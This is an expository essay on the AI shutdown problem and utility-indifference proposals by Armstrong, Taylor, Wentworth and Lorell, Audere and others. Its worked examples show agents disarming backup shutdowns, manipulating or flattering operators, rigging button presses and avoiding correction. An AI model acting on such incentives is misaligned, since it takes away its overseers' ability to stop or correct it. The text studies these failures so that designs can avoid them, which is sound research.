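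If the compensation were the average over all runs in which the agent kept its original goal, it would be 8, because nearly all of those runs are unpressed and have 6 to 10 units. The pressed half would then also be worth 8, and the plan would look better than the 5.5 paperclips it yields. If the compensation is instead the average over runs in which the helper pressed the button and the chance event stopped the change, it is 3, because those runs have 1 to 5 units. The plan is then worth half of 8 plus half of 3, which is 5.5, and the agent gains nothing from the helper's choice of when to press.

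Armstrong later used the same device for any change of goals. His LessWrong post *Proper value learning through indifference* considers an agent whose designers replace its utility function, and compensates the agent with the utility it would have expected had it kept the old one. He preferred to define that counterfactual through a random process that leaves the old function in place with probability 1 in 10^100. Conditioning on such an event is mathematically sound, and in practice the replacement always goes through. But no agent could learn from experience what happens after so rare an event, so it would have to predict this from its model of the world.

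### Unriggable events

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) generalized the idea in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. They call an event unriggable if, at every point in every possible history, its probability is the same under every policy the agent could follow from there. The coin toss meets this definition, but the press is riggable because it happens in 20 runs out of 100 if the agent watches and in 60 if the agent builds the arm.

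An agent can safely have one reward if an unriggable event happens and another if it does not, since it cannot shift probability between the two. Designers who want a shutdown button have the harder task of making the agent's reward depend on a riggable event. Armstrong and O'Rourke solve this with two unriggable stand-ins, Y_0 for the absence of a press and Y_1 for a press. Their "causal counterfactual" has four conditions, which in the terms of the shutdown problem are:

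1. After any history, Y_1 is no more likely than a press would be under the policy that makes a press least likely. Y_0 is no more likely than an unpressed button would be under the policy that makes that least likely.
2. Y_0 is statistically independent of U_N, and Y_1 is statistically independent of U_S.
3. After any history, at least one of Y_0 and Y_1 still has a probability above zero.
4. The agent's reward is U_N if Y_0 happens plus U_S if Y_1 happens.

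These conditions imply that the agent obeys. Once the operators have pressed the button, no policy can undo the press, so the first condition reduces the probability of Y_0 to zero. By the third condition, Y_1 is still possible. The agent's remaining reward is U_S if Y_1 happened and zero otherwise. Because U_S and Y_1 are independent, the expected reward is the probability of Y_1 times the expected value of U_S. The agent cannot affect that probability, so it maximises U_S. If the operators have definitely not pressed the button, the agent maximises U_N by the same argument.

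Taylor's die fits most of this definition. The block face can serve as Y_0 and the press face as Y_1, both are unriggable, and an agent that cannot see the die can never rule out both. But the independence condition can fail. If the agent has built the arm and then sees the button up, the coin has almost certainly landed heads, but in runs where the die lands on block, heads and tails are equally likely. The agent still pursues U_N, but it plans as though the coin were equally likely to have landed either way. Taylor named bets based on such beliefs as one of two problems with the objective. The other is how people react when the button fails to go down.

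### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the definition with a robot at a concert venue. The robot first decides who gets a wristband marking them as old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. Half of the people who arrive are adults and half are teenagers, and two-thirds of each group look their age. The robot can give someone a wristband, refuse one or ask for ID, but it loses 1 unit if it asks for ID. Staff then check the ID of a random 1 per cent of people. If the robot wrongly gave or refused a wristband, they correct the mistake and the robot loses 1 unit. At the bar, the robot gains 1 unit for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

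The designers want the wristband to determine whom the robot serves, but the robot also hands out the wristbands. Out of 600 arrivals, staff check 3 adults and 3 teenagers. If the robot sorts people honestly by appearance, 300 people end up with wristbands and buy drinks, and the robot is penalized for 2 of the 6 people checked. Its total is 298, or 149/300 per person. If it gives everyone a wristband, staff remove 3 of them, so it sells 597 drinks and incurs 3 penalties. Its total is then 594, or 99/100 per person, so the robot gives everyone a wristband.

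The correction makes a drink count only if staff have checked the person's age. The robot now gains 1 unit for serving someone they found to be an adult and loses 1 for serving someone they found to be too young.

| Policy, per 600 arrivals | Drinks sold | Penalties | Total if every drink counts | Total if only checked people's drinks count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by appearance | 300 | 2 | 298 | 3 − 2 = **1** |
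| Give everyone a wristband | 597 | 3 | **594** | 3 − 3 = 0 |

Under either policy, the 3 adults whom staff check end up with wristbands and the 3 teenagers end up without them, so the robot earns 3 units at the bar. Only the penalties differ, and they are lower for honest sorting. At the bar, the robot usually cannot tell whether staff checked the person in front of it. It knows that if they did, a person with a wristband must be an adult and a person without one must be a teenager, so it serves only people with wristbands.

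Armstrong and O'Rourke also prove that an agent rewarded only if an unriggable event happens will behave as though that event were certain. The robot could therefore keep its original rewards but receive them only for people whom staff have checked. It would then act as if staff checked everyone, and would again sort honestly.

The ID check differs slightly from an intervention on the wristband. An intervention would assign wristbands regardless of age, as Taylor's die moves the button regardless of what the operators think. Staff instead assign wristbands according to age, so conditioning on "checked and an adult" changes one's beliefs about age. This does no harm, because the robot cannot change anybody's age. The definition therefore covers more than interventions on the button. For example, inspectors could audit an agent at random and set the button based on their findings, provided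 that the agent could not influence those findings.

### What a default policy would have led to

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a "policy counterfactual", in which the reward depends on whether an event would have happened if the agent had always followed some default policy. The agent's real behaviour cannot change what would have happened under that policy, so the event is unriggable by construction.

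The designers choose always asking for ID as the robot's default policy. A robot that actually followed this policy would lose 1 unit per person, but the designers only suppose that it does. Under that default, a person would have received a wristband if and only if they are an adult. The robot therefore gains 1 unit for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving a teenager, whether or not the person is wearing a wristband. It hands out wristbands by appearance and serves the people it believes to be adults.

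In this version, the actual wristband is only evidence of age. If a guard took the wristband off a drunk adult, the robot would still have a reason to serve him, because he would have received a wristband under the default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the method good where a suitable default exists, but unsuitable where people need to control the agent through the actual event.

A shutdown button is a clear case of this. Suppose the default policy is to do nothing, and operators would press the button in 2 per cent of runs with an idle agent. The real agent starts diverting a river, and the operators press the button in alarm. They would not have pressed it if the agent had stayed idle, so the press is almost no evidence about what would have happened under the default. U_N still has a weight of about 0.98, and the agent keeps diverting the river. The causal counterfactual avoids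 this because it requires Y_0 to become impossible after a real press.

### Two subagents with a veto

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a LessWrong post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, applies do(·) to the button without fixing a branch weight. Their agent contains two subagents. One maximises E[U_N | do(button unpressed)] and the other maximises E[U_S | do(button pressed)]. Both take into account what the agent has observed. If either subagent vetoes an action, the agent takes a default action instead.

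The subagent for U_N plans as if the button were certain to stay up, and the subagent for U_S plans as if it were certain to go down. Wentworth and Lorell expect them to bet on the button's actual state, with the winner controlling the second action, because each is sure it will win. Until then, every action must be at least as good as the default for both. The subagent for U_S would veto the helper machine that ignores the button, which Taylor's agent built at q = 0.9, if the machine made U_S lower than the default did. But if the default is to do nothing and U_S is highest when the agent does nothing, this subagent will veto every other action.

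Wentworth and Lorell also claim that the agent will not manipulate the button, since neither subagent believes that anything in the world can affect it. They call this the least certain of their claims, because bets with outside parties might create an incentive to interfere. A reader asked whether the agent would still use the button to force good luck, by building a mechanism that presses it whenever things go badly. Wentworth and Lorell replied that this plan depends on the mechanism working, and that under do(·) both subagents act as though no such mechanism could work.

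Another commenter tried to construct a counterexample from three equally likely scenarios. In one the button is pressed, in another it is unpressed, and U_N and U_S are 0 in both. In the third, the agent wins a paperclip lottery and gains control of the button, and U_N is 6 and U_S is −6. If the agent leaves the button unpressed after winning, U_N averages 3 over the two unpressed scenarios and U_S is 0 in the pressed one. If it presses the button after winning, U_N is 0 in the unpressed scenario and U_S averages −3 over the two pressed ones. Both subagents would therefore agree to leave the button unpressed after a win.

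These averages come from conditioning. Under do(·), the subagent for U_N supposes that the button stays up in all three scenarios, and the subagent for U_S supposes that it goes down in all three. With the given utilities, the subagents' averages are 2 and −2 whatever the agent plans to do after winning, so neither subagent has a reason to prefer either plan. The commenter agreed that the objection had assumed ordinary conditioning.

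## Failures that come from intervening on the button

Taylor's agent cares only about worlds in which something other than the operators sets the button. In those worlds, the button's position has nothing to do with what anybody wants or does, so the agent has no motive to tamper with it. But in reality the button goes down because somebody pushes it, and an agent that ignores this when planning makes mistakes.

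Suppose the operators push the button in half of all runs and the button always responds. The table shows how often each combination occurs in reality and in the agents' models.

| Out of 100 runs | Push, button down | Push, button up | No push, button down | No push, button up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Conditioning on no press | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| do(not-Press) | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
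| do(Press) | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Conditioning gives the wrong frequencies but includes only combinations that occur. Under each intervention, half of the runs contain a combination that never occurs without intervention.

### Bets on a button that fails

Taylor pointed out that her agent will accept bets that make sense only if the button's position doesn't depend on whether people push it. Suppose somebody offers the agent a ticket for 1 unit that pays 5 units if a person pushes the button and it stays up. These gains and losses count equally under U_N and U_S. Under do(not-Press), the ticket pays in the half of runs in which a person pushes the button, so it is worth 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5. Under do(Press), it never pays, so it is worth −1. At q = 0.5, the agent values it at 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 and buys it. The real button always goes down when pushed, so the ticket never pays and the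 agent always loses 1 unit.

The seller takes no risk and can promise any prize. For a prize of 1,000 units, the agent would pay up to 0.5 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 250. If people pushed the button only once in 100 runs, the agent would pay up to 5, but the seller could bring the maximum back to 250 by raising the prize to 50,000.

An agent that conditions on no press refuses the ticket. It considers only runs without a press, and nobody has pushed the button in any of them, so it values the ticket at −1. However, it accepts bets against the press at any odds. Taylor's agent refuses the earlier bet, which gained 0.01 units without a press and lost 1,000 with one, because it values that bet at −499.995.

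The agent still misprices bets on the press, because it treats the press as having a probability of 1 − q. If the operators press the button in 10 runs out of 100, a ticket that costs 0.4 and pays 1 after a press loses 0.3 units on average, but at q = 0.5 the agent expects to gain 0.1. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, a LessWrong post that independently proposes the same kind of design, now opens with a notice that the work is obsolete because the design "will not make correct side bets on whether the button will be pressed."

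If the designers use the hidden die to imitate the intervention, the agent makes these bets without any false beliefs. It knows that the button almost always responds and that the 5-unit ticket will almost certainly lose. But its utility is 0 whenever the die shows blank, so it cares only about the rare runs where the mechanism holds the button up, and the ticket pays in half of those. A reader of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* objected that the two-subagent design makes an agent act on false beliefs, whereas Soares and colleagues had tried to get the right behaviour from the utility function alone. Using the die puts the distortion in the utility function instead of the beliefs, but the agent still buys the ticket.

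The mispricing continues after the agent sees the button. If it sees the button up, it still plans as though there were a 50 per cent chance that somebody pushed it. It would now value the ticket at 1.5, since only U_N counts. The mistake ends only when the agent learns directly whether anyone pushed the button.

Taylor raised the same problem in a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's proposal. Someone replied that it did not necessarily rule the design out, since an agent that accepts correction will probably be inefficient in some ways, but they knew of no argument that this inefficiency was unavoidable. They suggested adding a third subagent that uses the unmodified world model and cares only about making money from the other two. Its trades should pull the whole agent's betting odds towards the real probabilities. However, if the third subagent has bought claims that pay out after a press,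 it will profit from a press. The person who suggested it had no good argument either way on whether this would lead the agent to influence the button.

### Resistance to a backup shutdown

The other problem Taylor describes is more dangerous. Under do(not-Press), the shutdown button fails every time people push it. They will then try something else, such as cutting the power or, in her example, using bombs, so the agent plans for those responses.

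Suppose the operators push the button in 20 runs out of 100. If the button fails, they shut the agent down by other means, which reduces U_N from 100 to 0. The agent can prevent this shutdown, but doing so lowers U_N by 5. Under do(not-Press), U_N averages 80 without prevention and 95 with it. If prevention also lowers U_S by 5, then at q = 0.5 the agent gains 7.5 from U_N and loses 2.5 from U_S, so it prevents the shutdown. It would do so at any q above 0.25.

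Here too, the agent is betting that the button will fail. It gives up 5 units to protect against something that never happens, because the real button works. The agent has to prepare before it knows whether the button will respond, so it takes precautions in all 100 runs. If it disables the backup, the operators have no backup in any run.

The easiest precaution may be to work on the operators themselves. Taylor's example is psychological manipulation. If the agent could influence the operators so that they wanted a shutdown in only 5 runs out of 100, U_N under do(not-Press) would rise from 80 to 95. In the real world, the same manipulation would stop them from pushing the button in 15 runs where they otherwise would have. In the previous section's comparison, intervention removed the incentive to interfere with the operators' judgement, but that result depends on their judgement affecting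 U_N only through the button.

Conditioning does not produce this incentive when the button is reliable. If the button is up, nobody has pushed it, so nobody is looking for another way to shut the agent down. Prevention is then worth nothing, so the agent saves its 5 units. Even if the button failed once in 100 pushes, the incentive would be weak. 800 of 1,000 runs would end without a push and 2 with a failed push, so prevention would be worth 100 × 2 / 802, or about 0.25 units.

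The operators could promise not to use other means if the button fails. Taylor calls this brittle and unrealistic. The promise would also require them to give up their backup in the one situation where they would need it. *Stop button towards a causal solution* instead supposes that nobody wants a shutdown, which would remove the thwarted operators from the agent's unpressed branch.

A similar incentive can appear in the pressed branch. Under do(Press), the button goes down in 80 runs where nobody touched it, and the operators will probably want to restart the agent. If a restart reduces U_S from 3 to 0, preventing it is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 units under U_S.

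The agent also has no reason to look after the button or the people who use it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their agent would not particularly care if its actions killed the operators as a side effect. In the discussion of their proposal, a reader asked whether the subagent for U_S would at least veto removing the button. The answer was that it would not, because that subagent expects a press whether or not the button still exists.

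The agent does maintain the path from the button to its own behaviour. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes a robot filling a cauldron, whose stop button doesn't work because a circuit breaker is broken. If the robot's model always holds the button up, repairing the breaker is a waste of time. If the model gives each position a 50 per cent chance, the robot will make a small sacrifice to repair the breaker, because it wants to know which goal to pursue. It will make no sacrifice to repair anything that only affects whether the button goes down. It also has no strong reason to avoid pressing the button by accident, so it would step on a button left on the floor.

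### Blindness to warning signs

A button press usually has visible causes. Lightning may have struck the agent, or the operators may have noticed that it is making far too many paperclips, and somebody then reaches for the button. A sensible agent would start winding down its work when it saw the hand, but if the press is modeled as an intervention, the hand is no evidence about whether the button will be pressed.

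The clearest example is in a comment on Taylor and Olah's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. The post describes a close relative of Taylor's objective, in which the branch weights are the probabilities of a press and no press under the agent's own policy. For each button position, the agent calculates how well an alternative policy would do if something set the button to that position, then averages the results using the weights from its current policy. A policy is acceptable if no alternative scores higher.

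In the example, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, then makes either a paperclip or a staple. The button then goes down if and only if the coin landed heads. The agent earns α units for a paperclip if the button goes down, β units for a staple if the button stays up, and nothing otherwise. Nothing the agent does affects the button, so it should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails. The table uses α = 3 and β = 2.

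| Policy | Real average | Score under intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip after heads, staple after tails | **2.5** | 1.25 |
| Always a paperclip | 1.5 | **1.5** |
| Always a staple | 1 | 1 |
| Staple after heads, paperclip after tails | 0 | 1.25 |

The agent always makes paperclips. Under do(Press), the button goes down after tails as often as after heads, so a policy that follows the coin makes the right object only half the time. The agent gives the best policy the same score as the policy that is always wrong. If α and β were equal, all four policies would score the same, and the agent would make the right choice only by luck.

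Another commenter replied that this was the intended behaviour, because the coin matters only through its effect on the button and the designers had asked the agent to ignore effects through the button. The example's author agreed that the agent met that requirement, but also wanted it to react to signs of a coming press without trying to influence the press.

Conditioning with fixed weights solves the coin example. Every pressed run has heads and every unpressed run has tails, so the correct policy scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5. But an agent that conditions this way uses every correlation between the button and earlier events, including those it creates, so it would also build an arm to press the button after bad luck. Taylor's agent uses none of these correlations. To heed warnings without building the arm, an agent would have to treat existing correlations differently from those it creates.

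According to the source of the coin example, Taylor knew of a version that reacts to warnings but is not reflectively consistent, meaning the agent would want to change its own decision rule. The example from the previous section shows how Taylor's agent can ignore a warning. The agent could commit a site to production, which was worth 10 under U_N and 0 under U_S, or wait, which was worth 9 and 3. Suppose a hand reaches for the button in 10 runs out of 100, and the button is pressed in exactly those runs. At q = 0.9, committing scores 9 and waiting scores 8.4, so Taylor's agent commits even when it sees the hand, and gets 0 instead of 3.

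The designers could have the agent recalculate q whenever it learns something. Once the agent saw the hand, q would be 0 and it would wait. But at the start of the day, q is still 0.9 and the agent regards the hand as irrelevant. It calculates that in one run out of ten, seeing the hand will lead it to make a choice worth 0.6 units less. It would therefore give up as much as 0.06 units to avoid looking.

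An agent can also fail to treat its own actions as evidence that the button will be pressed. Taylor and Olah's post includes a game of ten turns. On each turn, the agent can make a paperclip, shut down for the rest of the game, press the button or destroy it. The operators press the button once the agent has made 8 paperclips. The agent scores 1 point per paperclip if the button is never pressed, and 1 point per turn spent shut down if it is.

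A commenter worked out which policy passes the test. The agent shuts down immediately with probability 4/9, and otherwise makes paperclips until it sees the press and then shuts down for the last two turns. The probability of a press is therefore 5/9, and the agent evaluates both plans as if this probability stayed the same whichever plan it followed. Each plan scores 50/9, or about 5.6 points.

In reality, the operators never press the button if the agent shuts down immediately, which scores 0, and always press it if the agent keeps working, which scores 2. The true average score is 10/9, or about 1.1. An agent could earn 7 points by making seven paperclips and stopping, but it would then be choosing its behaviour partly to stop the operators from pressing the button.

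### Whether another counterfactual would avoid bad bets

Conditioning and intervention lead to different bad bets. The example of the war between Northland and Southland, from *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (Audere, 2023), suggests that a better counterfactual would not avoid them all. As the second section showed, no agent with consistent preferences can always satisfy both sane pure bets (take the better bet when neither affects the event) and weak indifference (prefer an action that is better whether or not the event happens).

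We can apply the result to both kinds of agent by letting a Northland victory stand for the unpressed button and giving both branches the same utility function, as the proof does. The payoffs depend only on the winner, the bet and the courier's fee, so it makes no difference here whether we condition on the winner or intervene to set it. The evidential agent counts only the unpressed branch, and Taylor's agent counts both with q = 0.5.

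| Destination and bet | Real expected utility | Evidential agent | Taylor's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Northland, on Northland | 0.1 | **1.0** | **0.5** |
| To Northland, on Southland | **0.8** | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| To Southland, on Southland | 0.1 | 0.0 | **0.5** |
| To Southland, on Northland | **0.8** | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Both agents choose an action worth 0.1 when one worth 0.8 is available. To save the courier's fee, they bet on the country that the courier is about to persuade to surrender. Changing q does not help Taylor's agent, because each 0.1 action always scores 0.1 more than the 0.8 action with the same bet. Setting the weights to the real probabilities, as Taylor and Olah do, does not help either, because the only policy that then passes their test chooses between the two 0.1 actions with equal probability.

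The proof assumes that the agent can affect the event. If the event is unriggable, the two conditions do not conflict. An action that is better in both cases is then also better on average, so an ordinary expected-utility maximiser satisfies both conditions. Armstrong's chance event and Taylor's die therefore avoid the problem for bets on the event or the die, but not for bets about the button press.

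The proof also requires the agent to satisfy both conditions in every possible situation. An agent may never meet a courier, and many sets of available actions contain no cycle. But Audere shows how to construct a similar set of four actions for any utility function that ranks at least one outcome above another. Relatedly, Thornley's three theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause a button press, even when this means giving up something else they value.

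Audere derives weak indifference from the simpler condition that an agent should be indifferent between two actions if they have equal expected utility given a press and equal expected utility given no press. Suppose action A is better than action B in both cases, and action C gives the same results as A in each case but makes a press exactly as likely as B does. Sane betting requires the agent to prefer C to B, and the simpler condition makes it indifferent between A and C, so it must prefer A to B. A commenter asked how to construct C. In the war example, C might be using a courier who charges no fee, but nothing guarantees that such a courier exists. The argument works only if the agent has preferences about actions it may never be able to take.

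### Replies to the proof

One commenter was not convinced that the indifference conditions were desirable, because a shutdown can be evidence of low utility. For example, suppose half of all runs yield 10 units and half yield 0, and the agent can affect only which runs end in a button press.

| Out of 100 runs | Unpressed runs | Average | Pressed runs | Average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
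| Leave the operators alone | 60, of which 48 go well | 8 | 40, of which 2 go well | 0.5 | 5 |
| Provoke ten more presses | 50, of which 45 go well | 9 | 50, of which 5 go well | 1 | 5 |

The provocation moves ten runs from the unpressed group to the pressed group. Three of the ten go well, so on average they are worse than the unpressed runs and better than the pressed runs. Moving them therefore raises both averages, although no run's outcome has changed. Weak indifference was meant to stop the agent from using resources to influence the button, but here it requires the agent to prefer the provocation, and so cause extra presses, even if this uses up 0.4 units in every run. After subtracting those units, the unpressed average still rises from 8 to 8.6 and the pressed average from 0.5 to 0.6.

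The condition fails because it uses conditional averages. A causal version would compare the two actions under do(Press) and do(not-Press), where leaving the operators alone is worth 5 and provoking them is worth only 4.6. Taylor's agent satisfies this version and leaves them alone. But the causal version still conflicts with sane betting, because intervening to set the winner of the war gives the same payoffs as conditioning on who wins.

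Another commenter proposed letting the agent toss a coin between the two actions worth 0.8, so that each country won half the time and the agent favoured neither. This avoids a choice between two equally good actions, but it does not remove the contradiction. Weak indifference ranks each 0.8 action below the 0.1 action with the same bet, so the agent should also prefer a coin toss between the two 0.1 actions to a coin toss between the two 0.8 actions. Sane betting requires the opposite preference, because Northland wins half the time under either toss.

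In a further reply, a commenter replaces sane betting with a condition called "switched bets." The agent has an "on" switch, and when two actions make it equally likely that the switch is on, the agent compares them only by what happens if it is. This removes the cycle in the war example, because only one country's victory now matters. Audere answered that such an agent would risk a million dollars to win one cent by betting that nobody will press the shutdown button. The commenter was willing to give up some sane betting, since an agent with a shutdown button should not plan to secure good outcomes for itself after a press. That may be a reasonable aim, but the agent would also be willing to lose any amount of other people's money if the button were pressed.

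The commenter who had described the virus that makes people love the AI proposed a formula called "causal utility mixing":

λ_N · E[U_N | do(a), do(not-Press)] + λ_S · E[U_S | do(a), do(Press)]

Here, a is the agent's action. The designers choose the two weights according to how worried they initially are about needing to shut the agent down. The agent keeps these weights over several steps and switches to one utility function once the button's state is certain. The commenter thought that no utility function could represent this rule and that the agent must therefore be irrational in some way. In light of the proof, the commenter suspected that designers might want this, and left open whether the agent would keep the rule if it could modify itself.

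This is Taylor's objective, with q in place of λ_N and 1 − q in place of λ_S. Her die shows that a utility function can represent it, at least for one press, if the designers add a hidden mechanism to the world. The commenter reported that the formula handled every counterexample tried so far, including the asteroid. But the agent would still buy the ticket on a failed button, prevent the backup shutdown and ignore the hand.

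Intervening on the button does not clearly handle the virus either. Under do(not-Press), the agent gains nothing from making people unwilling to press the button, because the button stays unpressed anyway. But the virus is faster than careful trials, so it still scores higher under U_N. And making people love the AI becomes useful again if, unable to stop the virus with the button, they would try to stop it by other means.

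Audere does not conclude that the shutdown problem is unsolvable. A good solution would break one or both conditions in clear, limited ways, with losses within known bounds. Taylor's agent does not meet this standard. Its fixed weights limit the odds it will accept on bets about the press itself, and the other party must pay whenever the agent wins. But when the bet is about a button that fails, the other party almost never has to pay, so there is no limit on the prize it can promise or on how much the agent will pay for it.

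## The button's physical state or the human's decision

In *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, Taylor attributes both the agent's bets on a failed button and its resistance to a backup shutdown to its odd beliefs about how the button's position relates to what people intend and do. She would have preferred a form of indifference without a causal counterfactual, but did not know whether one exists. Another option is to apply the intervention earlier in the causal chain, to the operators' decision.

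In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, Armstrong (2017) explains why it is more natural to make the agent indifferent to the human's decision than to the button's physical state. If a chance event can block the operators' command, the agent has to plan for people who try to change its goals and fail, much as Taylor's agent plans for people whose button has failed. Designers would rather make the agent indifferent between worlds where people choose U_N and worlds where they choose U_S. Armstrong and O'Rourke's general theory allows the event to be either a loss of power or a designer's change to the reward function.

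### What the agent has reason to protect

Let X be the link in the chain that the designers choose to set. The agent takes the first action that maximises

q · E[U_N | do(X = continue); a1] + (1 − q) · E[U_S | do(X = stop); a1]

If X is the button, this is Taylor's objective. Anything that affects the outcome only through X drops out of both terms, because the intervention removes its effect on X. Anything on the causal path from X to the outcome still counts.

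Suppose undisturbed work is worth 10 under U_N, a clean shutdown is worth 3 under U_S, and continuing to work when the agent should have stopped is worth 0 under U_S. The agent learns which it should do only from the button. At q = 0.5, if every link works, the agent scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. If a fault keeps the signal from arriving, the agent keeps working in both branches and scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

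| Fault | Where it acts | Score if designers set the button | Score if designers set the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators believe a false progress report | Before the decision | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| A locked door keeps them from the button | Between decision and force | 6.5 | **5** |
| A wedge holds the button up | Between force and press | 6.5 | **5** |
| Somebody has cut the wire from the button | Between press and shutdown | **5** | **5** |

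The agent will give up as much as 1.5 units to repair a fault that lowers its score to 5, and nothing to repair one that leaves it at 6.5. So it has a reason to protect what is downstream of the variable the designers set, but not what is upstream. An agent whose designers set the button maintains the wire but doesn't care whether anybody can reach the button. An agent whose designers set the decision also unlocks the door and removes the wedge, because it wants the decision to take effect. Neither agent corrects the false report, because the report is upstream of both variables.

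This pattern requires weight on both branches. A working link is worth (1 − q) × 3 to the agent, or only 0.03 at q = 0.99. If only the unpressed branch counted, the link would carry only false alarms, and the agent would prefer to break it. Suppose accidents press the button in 2 of every 100 runs where nobody wants to stop the agent. At q = 0.5, a cover that people can lift is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 units, so the agent might fit one. A cover that nobody can lift prevents the same accidents but also blocks real requests, so it is worth 0.1 − 1.5 = −1.4 units.

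### The backup shutdown and the side bets

An agent may have a reason to attack something upstream even if it has no reason to protect it. The operators' wish to stop the agent can affect U_N without going through the button, for example through the power supply, and do(not-Press) doesn't block that effect. This is why Taylor's agent gave up 5 units to disarm the backup.

Setting the operators' decision instead of the button's physical state removes the agent's incentive to prevent a backup shutdown. If the operators decide to let the agent continue, they neither push the button nor look for another way to stop it, so preventing a backup shutdown would use up 5 units and gain nothing. The pressed branch improves too, because operators who have decided to stop the agent will not try to restart it, as they would if the button had gone down by itself.

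The agent also refuses the ticket that pays 5 units if a person pushes the button and it stays up. In one branch nobody pushes, and in the other the button works, so the ticket is worth −1 in both. The agent now pays attention to a hand reaching for the button, because the hand is a consequence of the decision and shows which branch the agent is in. In the earlier example with the production site, it can commit if it sees no hand and wait if it sees one, which scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3 at q = 0.9. Committing without looking scores 9, so the agent would give up as much as 0.3 units to look. It still ignores anything that comes before the decision, so it learns nothing from a lightning strike or an absurd number of paperclips until somebody reacts.

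Some frustrated operators remain, because the intervention changes their decision but leaves their opinion of the agent unchanged. Suppose the operators come to distrust the agent in 20 runs out of 100, and without the intervention would stop it every time. Under do(continue), they still distrust it but let it run, and they might halve its budget, reducing U_N from 10 to 5. U_N then averages 9, and at q = 0.5 the agent would give up nearly 0.5 units to flatter them into trusting it. Setting their judgement instead would remove this incentive, but the agent would then have to plan for people who see a disaster and still think well of the agent.

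Bad bets also remain, because the proof in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* applies to any event the agent can influence, including a human's decision. A ticket might cost 1 unit and pay 5 if the agent does something alarming and the operators let it continue. The agent values this ticket at 4 in the continue branch and −1 in the stop branch, which average 1.5. In reality, the operators stop the agent and it loses 1 unit. This is worse than betting on a broken button, because the agent has to do the alarming thing to have a chance of winning.

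### Conditioning on the decision

Using the human's decision instead of the button's physical state as the event helps much less under conditioning, because the two usually occur in the same runs. To make the event coincide with bad luck, the agent now has to influence people. For example, it might provoke them into stopping it whenever a project fails and win them over whenever one succeeds.

Armstrong's example is an AI whose operators will choose which of two utility functions, U_N or U_S, it should pursue. Left alone, they are equally likely to choose either, but the AI can force their choice. It also holds a lottery ticket that wins with probability 0.1. If the ticket loses, U_N will be 0 and U_S will be 0.5. If it wins, the AI can use the money to raise the chosen function to 1.

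Without manipulation, U_N averages 0.1 when the operators choose it, and U_S averages 0.55 when they choose U_S. An AI with no compensation would force them to choose U_S. With evidential compensation, it can do better by making them choose U_N if and only if the ticket wins. Conditional on their choosing U_N, the ticket has won and U_N is 1. If the compensation raises the other branch to match, the AI values this plan at 1 and leaving the operators alone at 0.1. If each branch's weight is fixed at 0.5, the AI still prefers the plan, which is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, while leaving the operators alone is worth 0.325.

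Armstrong argues that the plan is objectionable because of how it reaches the final state of affairs, not because of that state itself. Suppose another action made U_N certain to be 1 and, for unrelated reasons, the chance of the operators choosing U_N fell to 0.1. The AI would have done something useful, and designers would want it to ignore the change in the operators' choice. The lottery plan produces the same figures by sorting winning runs into U_N and losing runs into U_S. Out of 100 runs, it moves 45 losing runs from U_N to U_S and 5 winning runs from U_S to U_N. A correction for the net movement of 40 runs cannot undo both movements.

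An earlier version, *Corrigibility through stratified indifference*, called the counterfactual with this fault "causal". Taylor objected in a comment on the later post that the fault belongs to the evidential version, and Armstrong dropped the label.

### Stratified indifference

Armstrong's remedy is to sort the runs by what people would have chosen if the AI had done nothing. *Simplified explanation of stratification* gives an example in which people have written on a sheet of paper which utility function the AI should maximise, and the AI will read the paper in an hour. Before then, the AI could replace that function with one that is easier to maximise. But if its goal is to maximise the function that would have been on the paper without its interference, it gains nothing by changing the paper.

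Write ∅ for the default of doing nothing. The AI evaluates an action a as follows:

1. Suppose that it takes ∅, and work out the probability that people would choose each function.
2. Keep the cases where they would choose U_N, along with everything in them that the AI's actions cannot affect, such as the lottery draw and people's temperaments.
3. Replace ∅ with a in those same cases and calculate the average of U_N, even if a leads people to choose U_S.
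4. Do the same with U_S for the cases where people would have chosen U_S.
5. Combine the two averages, using the probabilities from step 1 as weights.

As a formula, this is

E_s(a) = P(U_N chosen | ∅) · E_∅,N[U_N | a] + P(U_S chosen | ∅) · E_∅,S[U_S | a]

where the subscripts on E mark the cases kept in steps 2 and 4. The method conditions on a human choice, but on the choice people would have made in a world where the AI had done nothing to influence it. It then intervenes on the AI's own action.

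The table applies this to the lottery, with each entry giving the total utility from that group of runs.

| Out of 100 runs | Function that counts | Leave the operators alone | Tie their choice to the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose U_N, ticket wins (5) | U_N | 5 | 5 |
| Would choose U_N, ticket loses (45) | U_N | 0 | 0 |
| Would choose U_S, ticket wins (5) | U_S | 5 | 2.5 |
| Would choose U_S, ticket loses (45) | U_S | 22.5 | 22.5 |
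| Total | | **32.5** | 30 |

The 45 losing runs that the plan moves to U_S still count under U_N, so they still score 0. In the third row, the plan makes the operators choose U_N after a win, so the AI later spends the money on U_N and leaves U_S at 0.5. This makes the plan slightly worse than leaving the operators alone. The AI therefore has a mild preference for not interfering, rather than strict indifference, because interference can make its later self pursue the wrong goal.

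This preference does not cover the choosing mechanism. Armstrong concedes that the agent would be content to lose the mechanism as long as the agent controlled its later self and could find out what people would have chosen. The agent would also want to rewrite its own decision rule unless the designers added further compensation.

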